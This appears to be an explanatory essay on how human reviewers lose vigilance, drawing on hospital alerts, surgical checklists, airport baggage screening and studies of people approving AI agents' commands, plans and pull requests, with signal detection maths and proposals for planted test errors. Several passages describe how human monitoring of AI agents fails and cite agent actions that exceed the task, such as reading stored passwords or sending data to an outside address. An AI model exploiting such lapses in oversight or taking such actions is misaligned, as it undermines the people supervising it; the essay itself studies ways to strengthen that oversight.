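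By this standard, the studies of trial, reminder and depression alerts are all incomplete, because none of them established which individual responses were right. Two of them show that a prompt can remain effective for months, but the studies can't show whether the responses that disappeared were important.

### Changing how a warning looks

Ancker and colleagues point out that if habituation is a strong cause of doctors ignoring alerts, hospitals could retire old alerts or change their appearance so that they seem new. A new colour or layout doesn't add information or reduce work, so it should do little for doctors who are overloaded or have learned that an alert seldom matters.

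Researchers could test whether habituation makes doctors respond less to repeated alerts by varying how the alerts look. Half the doctors would see a fixed design and the other half one that changes every week, with the same content at the same frequency. If the second group kept responding to important alerts for longer, habituation must be part of the problem. The experiment would have to run through several design changes, since people can also get used to an alert that keeps changing. It would also have to count appropriate responses, because an unfamiliar design might attract more clicks on useless alerts as well.

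The New York data give some reason to expect novelty to help modestly at best, because five of the six new reminders had no early peak. Varying the content may be more promising. The depression alert displayed each patient's score, and Murad and colleagues recommend that designers show the figures that triggered an alert, so that serious cases stand out. Doctors might have responded more in severe cases even without the score, but a score that differs between patients gives them a reason to read the alert.

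### The surgical checklist in the record and on video

Alerts mostly require a click from one person, whereas the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, introduced in 2008, requires a whole team to stop and confirm things aloud, which should make it harder to skip. The checklist has also been in use long enough to show how responses to a compulsory check change over time.

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared checklist records with video of 45 gynaecological operations, filmed in one Copenhagen operating theatre in 2021. The hospital's checklist had 28 items in three phases: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left. A nurse ticked the items off on a computer. The records showed teams completing 89% of the items on average, but the video showed them completing 47%.

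| Item | Completed on video | Ticked in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, before the first cut | 100% | 100% |
| Surgeon's review of critical events to expect | 69% | 91% |
| Count of needles, instruments and sponges | 42% | 100% |
| Introduction of the team | 7% | 96% |
| Equipment problems | 8% | 95% |

(The figures for the count and for equipment problems cover only operations with a final phase.)

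The researchers counted an item as done only if someone said it aloud at the right time, which exaggerates the gap. For instance, teams counted the sponges aloud in every operation, but often too early to qualify, and they checked the anaesthesia machine without announcing it. This strict definition explains less of the gap for introductions, which can only be done aloud. The records also show a final phase in 42 operations, although teams carried it out in only 36.

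*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) found a similar discrepancy on a larger scale. Hospitals in the state reported that the checklist was standard practice, but trained observers made 854 observations at ten of them and found that teams often did not follow it fully.

The Copenhagen videos show that a check can be marked complete when the team has only half-completed it, even when team members know they are being filmed. These findings don't prove that performance declined, because both studies measured it at only one point in time and the teams may never have used the whole list. But an organisation that judged its reviewers by ticked boxes could miss a decline entirely.

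Results for patients are mixed. Møller and colleagues recount that 101 Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in 98% of operations, yet deaths and complications did not fall in the three months after its introduction. Critics replied that the hospitals had reported their own use, that staff had received no formal training, and that there had been little time for a benefit to appear. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found inconsistent improvement in adverse events after surgery.

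*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a study by Ramsay and colleagues of hospital admissions in Scotland between 2000 and 2014, which linked the checklist to a 37% relative reduction in deaths after surgery. The death rate fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before hospitals began introducing the checklist, 0.069 points a year while they were introducing it, and 0.019 points a year afterwards.

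Improvement slowed but did not reverse. One would expect a reversal if the checklist had worked only while it was new. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement, so a general advance in hospital care is a less likely explanation. However, the checklist was part of a wider national safety programme, and other parts of it may have kept deaths down.

The Scottish figures also don't show how carefully teams were using the checklist by 2014. Deaths could stay low even if teams read out fewer items, as long as the checks had become routine. The sponge counts in Copenhagen may be an example, since teams did them every time, whether or not they did them when the checklist required.

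## How scrutiny changes among people who approve AI actions and code

A study of people who approve an AI agent's actions showed every participant one command they should have refused. It could therefore test whether the responses that disappeared were ones that mattered, which the hospital studies could not do.

The agent was Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, it asks for permission before running a command or changing a file, and a developer may answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day.

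### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In a study reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

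143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The artificial setting probably also lowered the catch rate, since the testers were not working on their own code and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described similar habits at work. They said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time.

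The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's position was random. If the position wasn't random, the testers who saw the command late may have differed from the others from the start. Even if it was, someone who reads every prompt carefully might never reach the fiftieth. Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers the 5% covers. If it were 100, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 11%, which is still below the early rate. If the fall is real, it could be habituation or a reasonable guess, after 50 harmless prompts, that the next would be harmless too.

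The fall accounts for few of the misses, whatever caused it. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as those who saw the command early, they would have refused about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143 and still approved the other 874. Some testers may already have been in the habit of approving everything, and others may not have recognised the danger. Anthropic calls the participants professional testers, but a chart caption quoted by Willison (2026) calls them developers, so it isn't clear how much they knew about such commands.

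People do much better when they know what to look for. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Over more than 40,000 plays, the average player caught two-thirds of the threats. The game was not a controlled study. About 34% of its commands were threats, but real threats are much rarer, and even attentive people miss more errors when errors are rare.

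In the game, players missed only 12% of obviously destructive commands, but 35% of commands that went beyond the task, for instance to read stored passwords. They most often missed a familiar-looking command to run one of the project's own scripts. Nearly two-thirds approved it, although the log above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside address. Players also raised many false alarms, and 45% blocked a harmless command that deletes old build files.

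### Single permissions and whole plans

Anthropic's figures from ordinary use show that users reject 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of Claude Code's plans for whole tasks. Perhaps people pay more attention when decisions are fewer and larger. If so, an organisation could get more careful review by combining many small approvals into a few larger ones.

But the rejection rate also depends on what share of items deserve rejection. Suppose users review permission prompts and plans equally carefully, rejecting 90% of the items they should and 1% of the rest. If 2% of prompts and 43% of plans deserve rejection, they would reject about 3% of prompts and 39% of plans. The gap between the two rates could arise without any difference in attention.

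Plans probably deserve more objections, because they deal with what the user wants. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

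The same survey also suggests that developers who review code carefully don't always review actions carefully. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. They were not significantly less likely to do so than other developers. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%, compared with 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long they had used agents.

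A high rejection rate doesn't mean people read plans closely. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners, and six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or passing them straight through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. The practitioners often checked whether the agent had understood the request, not whether its proposal would work. A user can do that at a glance and still reject many plans. High rejection rates also aren't universal. Felder and colleagues cite another coding tool whose users approved 82% of plans.

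*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people refuse more when they see fewer prompts. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, then answered only the prompts that the rules left open, an average of 10.9.

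The group with fewer prompts approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions it was asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every prompt. Part of this gap could be a selection effect, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see the prompts they would have refused. But 60% of unrequested actions still went ahead when the actions that the rules settled automatically are included. In a third group, a model handled some actions so that participants saw only ten prompts each, and they approved 46% of the unrequested actions.

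These results suggest that fewer prompts alone don't make people more careful, but 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Yan also added some people to the group with rules later, without random assignment. Some approvals may have been sensible, since most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

A more direct test would be to put the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a single permission prompt for others, then compare how many in each group notice it. If plans get more attention, more people should catch the step in the plan, although a long plan could make it easier to overlook.

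### Approval of AI-written code over seven months

AI agents also submit finished code, usually as pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone can approve, comment on or send back. The website GitHub keeps a public record of these reviews, so researchers can follow the same reviewers for months.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on popular public projects. Their 11,429 reviews covered about seven months in 2025. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths:

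| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The remaining reviews contained comments but no verdict. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest stayed the same.

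On the same projects, approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests didn't get smaller, so a drop in size doesn't explain the rise. A reviewer's experience also predicted approval much better than the calendar date did.

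Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation. Their main evidence is the fall in comments, which was largest among reviewers whose approval rates rose most. They argue that reviewers who had rightly learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. This argument seems weak, because careful reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the code had fewer faults. The median time to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but that includes the time a pull request spent waiting for someone to open it, so it doesn't show how closely reviewers inspected the code.

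*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026) is a reanalysis of the same data by two of the same researchers and a new colleague. It examined the wording of 10,104 inline comments, measuring how varied the words were (in two ways), how often comments referred to specific code, and whether they asked a question or called for a definite change. None of the four measures declined with experience. Average comment length also barely changed, from 17.6 words at the start to 17.5 at the end.

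Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the comments were no worse by these measures. This is some evidence against a general decline in care, but it isn't decisive, because a reviewer who approves code without reading it leaves no comment to measure. The rise in approval was also small, according to the reanalysis, at about a quarter of a standard deviation between each reviewer's earlier and later reviews.

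### Whether the code got better

The agents received updates during 2025, so their code may have improved and reviewers may have been right to relax. The comparison with human-written code doesn't rule this out, since human programmers had no similar updates. The link with experience doesn't rule it out either, because reviewers who also choose the agent's tasks may learn with practice which ones the agent does well.

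Better code could also raise the approval rate simply because the researchers counted reviews rather than pull requests, and a single pull request can have several reviews. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found an average of 3.6 human reviews for each pull request from GitHub Copilot, one of the agents in the study. If a reviewer comments three times before approving, 25% of those reviews are approvals. If better code needs only one round of comments, 50% are approvals, even though the reviewer eventually approves every pull request in both cases.

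There is some direct evidence of improvement. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the changes that had introduced the bugs. The share of agents' pull requests that introduced these bugs fell significantly between the second and third development quarters in the study. But there has usually been less time to find bugs in newer code, which could produce a similar fall.

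Kraishan used the same collection of pull requests as Yu and colleagues to measure how often projects undid a change within 90 days. Projects undid 6.1% of changes by OpenAI's Codex, 12.5% of Copilot's and 14.5% of those by another agent, Devin, compared with 11.5% of those by humans. These figures don't show whether any agent improved over the seven months, but comparing the rates for earlier and later changes could.

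*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, as the share written with AI rose from almost nothing to about 90%. The load on each reviewer doubled, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. The rate at which developers undid or repaired accepted changes stayed flat, which seems to suggest that human review remained effective. But automated reviewers had taken over much of the checking by then and may have caught faults that people no longer noticed.

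A flat rate could also conceal a real loss of vigilance. Let *q* be the share of pull requests that contain a serious fault when they arrive, and *m* the share of those faulty ones that reviewers approve. The share of all pull requests that are both faulty and approved is then

*q* × *m*

Suppose that at first 20% of pull requests are faulty and reviewers approve 30% of those. Then 6% of all pull requests are faulty and get approved (0.20 × 0.30). If the agents improve until only 10% of pull requests are faulty, but reviewers now approve 60% of those, the figure is still 6% (0.10 × 0.60). Reviewers would be missing twice the share of faults, with no visible change in the code that projects accept.

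The reanalysis suggests defect rates after acceptance as the cleanest test of whether the code improved, but those rates measure only the product of *q* and *m*. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 accepted bug fixes by AI agents and found that acceptance itself was not a reliable sign of good code.

To separate the two quantities, independent engineers would have to examine a random sample of agents' pull requests as first submitted, including those that reviewers later rejected. The engineers should not know the date or the reviewer's decision. The sample should cover the beginning and end of each reviewer's experience and include only pull requests that people reviewed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no human review on record, and these unreviewed pull requests may differ from the rest.

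If *q* fell and *m* stayed the same, the code got better and reviewers remained as careful as before. If *m* rose while *q* stayed the same, reviewers became less careful. If *q* fell and *m* rose, reviewers relaxed, and whether they were right to depends on how the harm from the extra missed faults compares with the time saved. In the study of 1,053 testers, better output can't explain the low catch rate, because everyone saw a dangerous command.

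### Rotation and audits of approval runs

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody reviews too large a share of the agents' code. They also suggest a second inspection when someone approves a long run of pull requests, and a dashboard that shows reviewers their approval rate beside later defects. Mitchell and colleagues also propose breaks and shifts, and would track how long reviews take and how often people disagree with the agent. Neither group tested any of these measures.

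Rotating reviewers makes sense if experience with the agents makes them careless. But even the testers who met the dangerous command early in a session approved it about 83% of the time, so a fresh reviewer may not be vigilant. Rotation can also remove knowledge. A practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction recorded deep in another team's documentation. A reviewer who had just arrived would be less likely to know about it. And if the code really has improved, rotation removes reviewers who have learned what the agent does well.

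Whether a long run of approvals suggests careless review depends on how often approval is expected. If 97% of permission prompts deserve approval, a perfectly careful user has about a 22% chance of approving 50 in a row (0.97⁵⁰), so such a run is weak evidence of carelessness. Someone who approves 42.4% of code reviews would approve ten in a row only about once in 5,000 tries, if the decisions were independent. That run is worth checking, but the submissions may all have been good, so the auditor has to inspect the code itself.

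Mitchell and colleagues also warn that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may adapt to whatever the organisation measures. A reviewer who knows about the audits could occasionally reject a harmless change to break up a run of approvals.

Felder and colleagues built a tool that separates the assumptions in an agent's plan from the technical detail and lets users reject each assumption directly. In a trial with 16 developers, people using it spent longer on review, made more requests about what the software should do and how to verify it, and felt more in control. But each developer used the tool for only one task, so the trial can't show whether they would still read the assumptions after reviewing many plans.

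An organisation could test rotation by randomly assigning some teams to it and comparing their misses and false alarms with those of the other teams over several months. To identify faulty changes, it would need to either plant the faults itself or have engineers examine a sample without knowing the reviewers' decisions.

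## Rare errors and planted test cases

A reviewer who never gets tired or bored can still miss most errors if errors are rare enough. The tendency to miss a larger share of errors as they become rarer is called the prevalence effect. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make yes-or-no decisions from uncertain evidence, explains why this happens and why planting errors in the material under review might help.

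### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

Suppose a reviewer gives every AI output a score for how suspicious it looks. Faulty outputs score higher on average, but the scores overlap because a sound discharge summary can be oddly worded and a wrong dose can look ordinary. In the simplest version of the theory, scores for sound outputs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for faulty outputs follow the same curve, shifted toward higher scores by a distance called *d′* ("d-prime").

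This distance is the reviewer's sensitivity, or how well they can tell faulty outputs from sound ones. The decision threshold, *k*, is the score above which they reject an output. Lowering it produces fewer misses but more false alarms:

miss rate = Φ(*k* − *d′*)

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*k*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

At the best threshold, approving an output and rejecting it would do the same harm on average. If a share *p* of outputs is faulty, a miss does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *F*, that threshold is

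*k* = *d′*/2 + (1/*d′*) × ln[(1 − *p*)*F* / (*pM*)]

The first term is the midpoint between the two curves. The second raises the threshold when faulty outputs are rare and lowers it when misses are costly. For a reviewer with a *d′* of 2, the formula gives:

| Faulty outputs | Harm of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best threshold | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Equal | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
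| 1 in 10 | Equal | 2.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | Equal | 3.30 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 times as great | 0.99 | 16% | 16% |

In every row, the reviewer is equally good at spotting faults. When 10 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, a threshold of 3.30 leads to nine misses and usually no false alarms. A threshold of 1.00 would lead to only one or two misses but 157 false alarms. If both mistakes do equal harm, the reviewer does best with the threshold of 3.30, even though it catches only one more fault than approving all 1,000 outputs unread.

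If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the extra harm offsets the rarity of errors, and the miss rate returns to about 16%. The reviewer then rejects 158 sound outputs to catch eight faulty ones. Greater sensitivity reduces misses with fewer false alarms. With a *d′* of 3 and equal harms, a reviewer would miss 51% of errors instead of 90% when one output in a hundred is faulty, with almost no extra false alarms. Showing the medication chart beside each dose might increase sensitivity in this way, because it makes a wrong dose easier to recognise.

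### Searching for rare targets

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the prevalence effect in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

People may miss rare targets because they get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too fast. Wolfe and Van Wert tested this by putting targets in 98% of images (abstract quoted in Schneier, 2010, *The Limits of Visual Inspection*). False alarms rose, as expected if people needed less evidence to report a target, but people did not give the now common "target present" answer any faster. Hasty answers do cause some misses. Chen and Howe (2016) note in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that letting people correct their last answer fixes many of these in easy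 searches but doesn't help in harder ones.

By 2007, Wolfe's group had tried seven remedies, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only one improved the detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy inserted bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback after each answer. For every 1,000 images with rare targets, people saw 400 extra images, half of which contained a target. People no longer missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, but they raised more false alarms.

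Other groups have had little success with different methods. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several failures, including using an eye tracker to show people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, and enforcing delays. Telling doctors to slow down has had similarly disappointing results.

Radiologists also miss more cancers at work when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 test mammograms to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half the test cases showed cancer, compared with about 1% of all the mammograms the radiologists read. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the test cases. Six of them later read only the 100 test cases in a laboratory, so half the cases they saw showed cancer, and they missed 12%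 of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that colleagues had missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. False alarms were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be chance. These rates imply that the radiologists' threshold was only about 0.2 higher in the clinic. If each type of error were equally serious in both settings, the threshold would have been more than 2 higher according to the formula. People shift their threshold in the direction the formula predicts, but by much less, so real reviewers probably won't miss 90% of errors just because only one output in a hundred is faulty.

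### A higher threshold or less attention

When errors are rare, reviewers could also pay less attention, which would lower their sensitivity. Suppose a reviewer with 16% misses and 16% false alarms starts to miss 54% of errors. If they only raised their threshold, their false alarms will fall to about 2%. If they instead started approving 45% of outputs without reading them, their false alarms will fall only to about 9%, and their measured *d′* will drop from 2 to 1.3. An organisation needs to know both the miss rate and the false alarm rate to distinguish a higher threshold from inattention. Breaks might help an inattentive reviewer, but they give an attentive reviewer no reason to lower a raised threshold.

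Detection can also decline over time for reasons other than inattention. A reviewer who doesn't know how rare errors are will learn this on the job and may gradually raise their threshold for flagging one. The testers who saw a dangerous command late in a session, after dozens of harmless ones, may have done this.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity greatly raised the threshold (Hedges' *g* of 1.80) but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average is probably lower.

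Inattention may still matter more than those figures suggest. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for a letter that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and once the statistical models accounted for this, prevalence explained little more. This happened even though the search had no time limit, which should make mind wandering less harmful. Mammograms have no time limit either. They stay on the screen until the reader moves on, whereas older vigilance experiments had people watch for brief signals, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out.

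Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering explains much of the effect but not all of it. Their experiment gave people no feedback on their answers. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shifts more when people get feedback after every answer, so there may have been a smaller shift to detect in the Dewis experiment.

### Planted threats at airports

Airports use planted test cases in routine baggage screening. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then tells the security officer that the threat was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many countries require the system. It shows officers threats more often, gives them feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get, and measures their performance.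 Under EU rules, officers who find too few of the planted threats must retrain and pass a test before returning to screening.

There is some evidence that the system improves detection. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates at airports that had adopted it than at those that hadn't. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and performance data from the system are classified.

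An experiment with newly trained American officers gives more direct support. They searched five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many threats. They did better on that set and, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, stayed better on the fifth, when threats were rare again. Chen and Howe report that the officers' sensitivity improved and their threshold fell, but warn that in other experiments the benefit of a burst of threats wore off within a few dozen images, so an organisation would probably have to keep planting errors.

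### Feedback and probabilities in medical image labelling

Feedback on every item can make the prevalence effect worse. When targets are rare, most of the feedback confirms that nothing was there, which may lead people to expect nothing next time. Which items come with feedback could therefore affect how often people miss targets.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested this on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants had to identify blast cells, which are cancerous, in images of white blood cells. They got no feedback on two-thirds of the images, and 20% of those showed blasts. For the other third, they saw the right answer after labelling each image.

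The researchers randomly divided the platform's users into four groups. For half the groups, 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, and for the other half 50% did. Within each half, one group answered yes or no and the other gave a probability from 0% to 100%. The results below are for the images without feedback, where a probability below 50% counts as "no":

| Feedback images and answers | One person: misses | One person: false alarms | Nine people combined: misses | Nine people combined: false alarms |
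|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% blasts, yes or no | 35–40% | 10–15% | 28% | Below 3% |
| 20% blasts, probabilities | 35–40% | 10–15% | Much lower than 28% | Below 3% |
| 20% blasts, probabilities recalibrated for each person | 58% | 3% | About 55% | Below 3% |
| 20% blasts, recalibrated for each person and then for the group | 58% | 3% | 9% | 3% |
| 50% blasts, either kind of answer | Lower than with 20% | Higher than with 20% | Lower than with 20% | Higher than with 20% |

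Balanced feedback reduced misses and raised false alarms, leaving the two rates much closer together. It also raised the overall share of blasts that people saw from 20% to 30%, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they responded to the feedback itself or to seeing more blasts.

Recalibration corrects the probabilities afterwards. If *p* is the original probability and *f* the corrected one, then

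ln[*f*/(1 − *f*)] = α × ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] + β

A positive β raises every probability, and an α above 1 pushes probabilities further from 50%. The researchers chose the values that best fitted the feedback images, where they knew the right answers, and applied those values to the other images.

In one example, about three-quarters of the images to which the group gave an average blast probability of 29% to 43% were blasts. An α of 1 and a β of 1.7, values chosen here for illustration, change a probability of 35% to 75%, so the image counts as a blast instead of being missed.

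Correcting each person's answers separately made misses more common. When only a fifth of images show blasts, a doubtful image usually doesn't show one, so an accurate probability that it does is often below 50%. Nine people together know more than any one of them, but averaging their cautious answers doesn't remove the caution. The second correction, made to the group's answer, fixed this.

Reviewers of AI could also estimate the probability that an output is faulty, and the organisation could then choose the threshold for rejecting or rechecking it. The best threshold is *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm done by a false alarm and *M* is the harm done by a miss. That is 50% when both mistakes do equal harm, and about 1% when a miss does 100 times as much. Few people could reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance, so the organisation would need to recalibrate their estimates against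 outputs whose faults are known. The method also depended on nine people judging the same image, and few organisations could afford to pay that many people to review every AI output.

### When majority voting fails

Adding reviewers can make matters worse if they decide by majority. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier laboratory study in which students classified the same kinds of cell. When only 10% of the cells were blasts, students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average.

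If each person independently misses an error with probability *q*, a majority of three misses it with probability

*q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*)

This is lower than *q* when *q* is below one half and higher when *q* is above it:

| Each person misses | Majority of three misses | Majority of seven misses |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 13% |
| 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.7% |

At 51.1% the harm is slight, but six extra people have added nothing. In the students' data, too, misses rose as the group grew.

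Majority voting can reduce misses less than expected even when individuals miss fewer than half of the targets. On DiagnosUs, people who answered yes or no after 20% feedback missed 35% to 40% of blasts. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote among nine people would have missed 17% to 27%, but the actual rate was 28%, probably because people tended to miss the same images.

Breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria uses a form of majority voting. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and if they disagree, a third decides. An organisation that worries more about missed errors could instead look more closely at any output that even one reviewer rejects. Three reviewers who each missed 51.1% of errors would together miss only 13%, if their mistakes were independent. If each also rejected 3% of sound outputs, nearly 9% of sound outputs would need the closer look.

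### How closely planted errors must resemble real ones

Planted errors seem to help people find only the kinds of error that get planted. Becker and colleagues had students search for two rare letters, T and O, among similar shapes. They added 50 displays with planted targets to 150 ordinary ones and circled the target after each answer. When every planted target was the same letter, students found more real examples of that letter but no more of the other. In a later experiment, one letter made up 80% of the planted targets, and eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling that letter.

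Planted errors need not match real ones exactly. Wolfe's bursts used different guns and knives from those in the main task and still worked. But in another of Wolfe's experiments, described by Chen and Howe, a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. Planted wrong doses might therefore draw a doctor's attention to doses without helping the doctor notice that a remark about a painful foot is missing.

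Reviewers may also be more likely to miss the kinds of error they rarely see. In a mobile game about airport screening, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If so, an organisation with dozens of known kinds of error would have to plant examples of each one regularly.

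People may also learn to recognise the planted cases. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport officers to rate 600 images with projected threats. The officers judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto bags. Officers who learn to look for these signs could score well on planted cases without getting better at finding real threats.

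Planted errors in AI drafts could have the same weakness. The wrong metformin dose came with a false reason that made it look consistent with the rest of the summary. A planted error that changed only the dose would be easier to catch. Reusing the system's real errors would be more realistic, but the organisation can reuse only those that somebody noticed.

### False alarms and extra work

Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets could replace the second reader in breast screening. Students searched simulated mammograms for blurred discs that stood for tumours. In one condition, two people read each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image, along with extra images containing planted tumours, which raised the share of images with a tumour from 4% to 44%. Reviewers then checked anything that person had marked.

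The planted tumours probably increased the number of real ones found, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. The students' ability to tell tumours from non-tumours stayed about the same. Only 14 students did the initial searches, so the estimates are rough, but Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

To raise the share of faulty items from *p* to *q*, an organisation must plant (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *q*) errors for every real item. Take 1,000 AI outputs, 10 of them faulty, and a reviewer with a *d′* of 2 who gives both mistakes equal weight. If the reviewer adopts the best threshold for the mixture they see, the results are:

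| Planted errors | Faulty items overall | Real errors caught | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | Fewer than 1 |
| 100 | 10% | 5 | 18 |
| 980 | 50% | 8 | 157 |

With 100 planted errors, reviewers raise about five more false alarms and read 28 planted items for each extra real error they catch. That could be worthwhile for drug doses but not for meeting notes. In practice, both the benefit and the number of false alarms would probably be smaller, because people shift their thresholds less than would be optimal under the formula.

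Paying people more for finding rare targets could lower the threshold without adding items to read. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that reward reduced the prevalence effect.

### Planted errors as training and measurement

Feedback on a planted error can change what a reviewer expects and also teach them something, much as comparing look-alike diseases protected the Brazilian residents a week later. In another of Becker's experiments, planted targets without feedback helped students find only the letter planted most often. With feedback, students also got somewhat better at finding the letter that made up 20% of the planted targets.

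Planted errors also directly measure how often reviewers miss errors, which approval records can't do. Evans and colleagues suggest using them for routine audits of radiologists. Their software kept the invented patients out of the official records. A system for AI drafts would similarly have to remove every planted error, including those the reviewer approved, before a wrong dose could reach a patient.

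Judging an individual this way takes many planted errors. The 100 test cases were enough to assess the department, but each radiologist saw only seven or eight of them on average, too few to assess any one person. If a reviewer catches 8 of 10 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%. If they catch 80 of 100, it runs from about 71% to 87%.

A good score on planted errors may not carry over to real ones. Officers at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied found 88% of projected threats, yet *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. The figures come from different settings, and the projected threats may have been easier to find.

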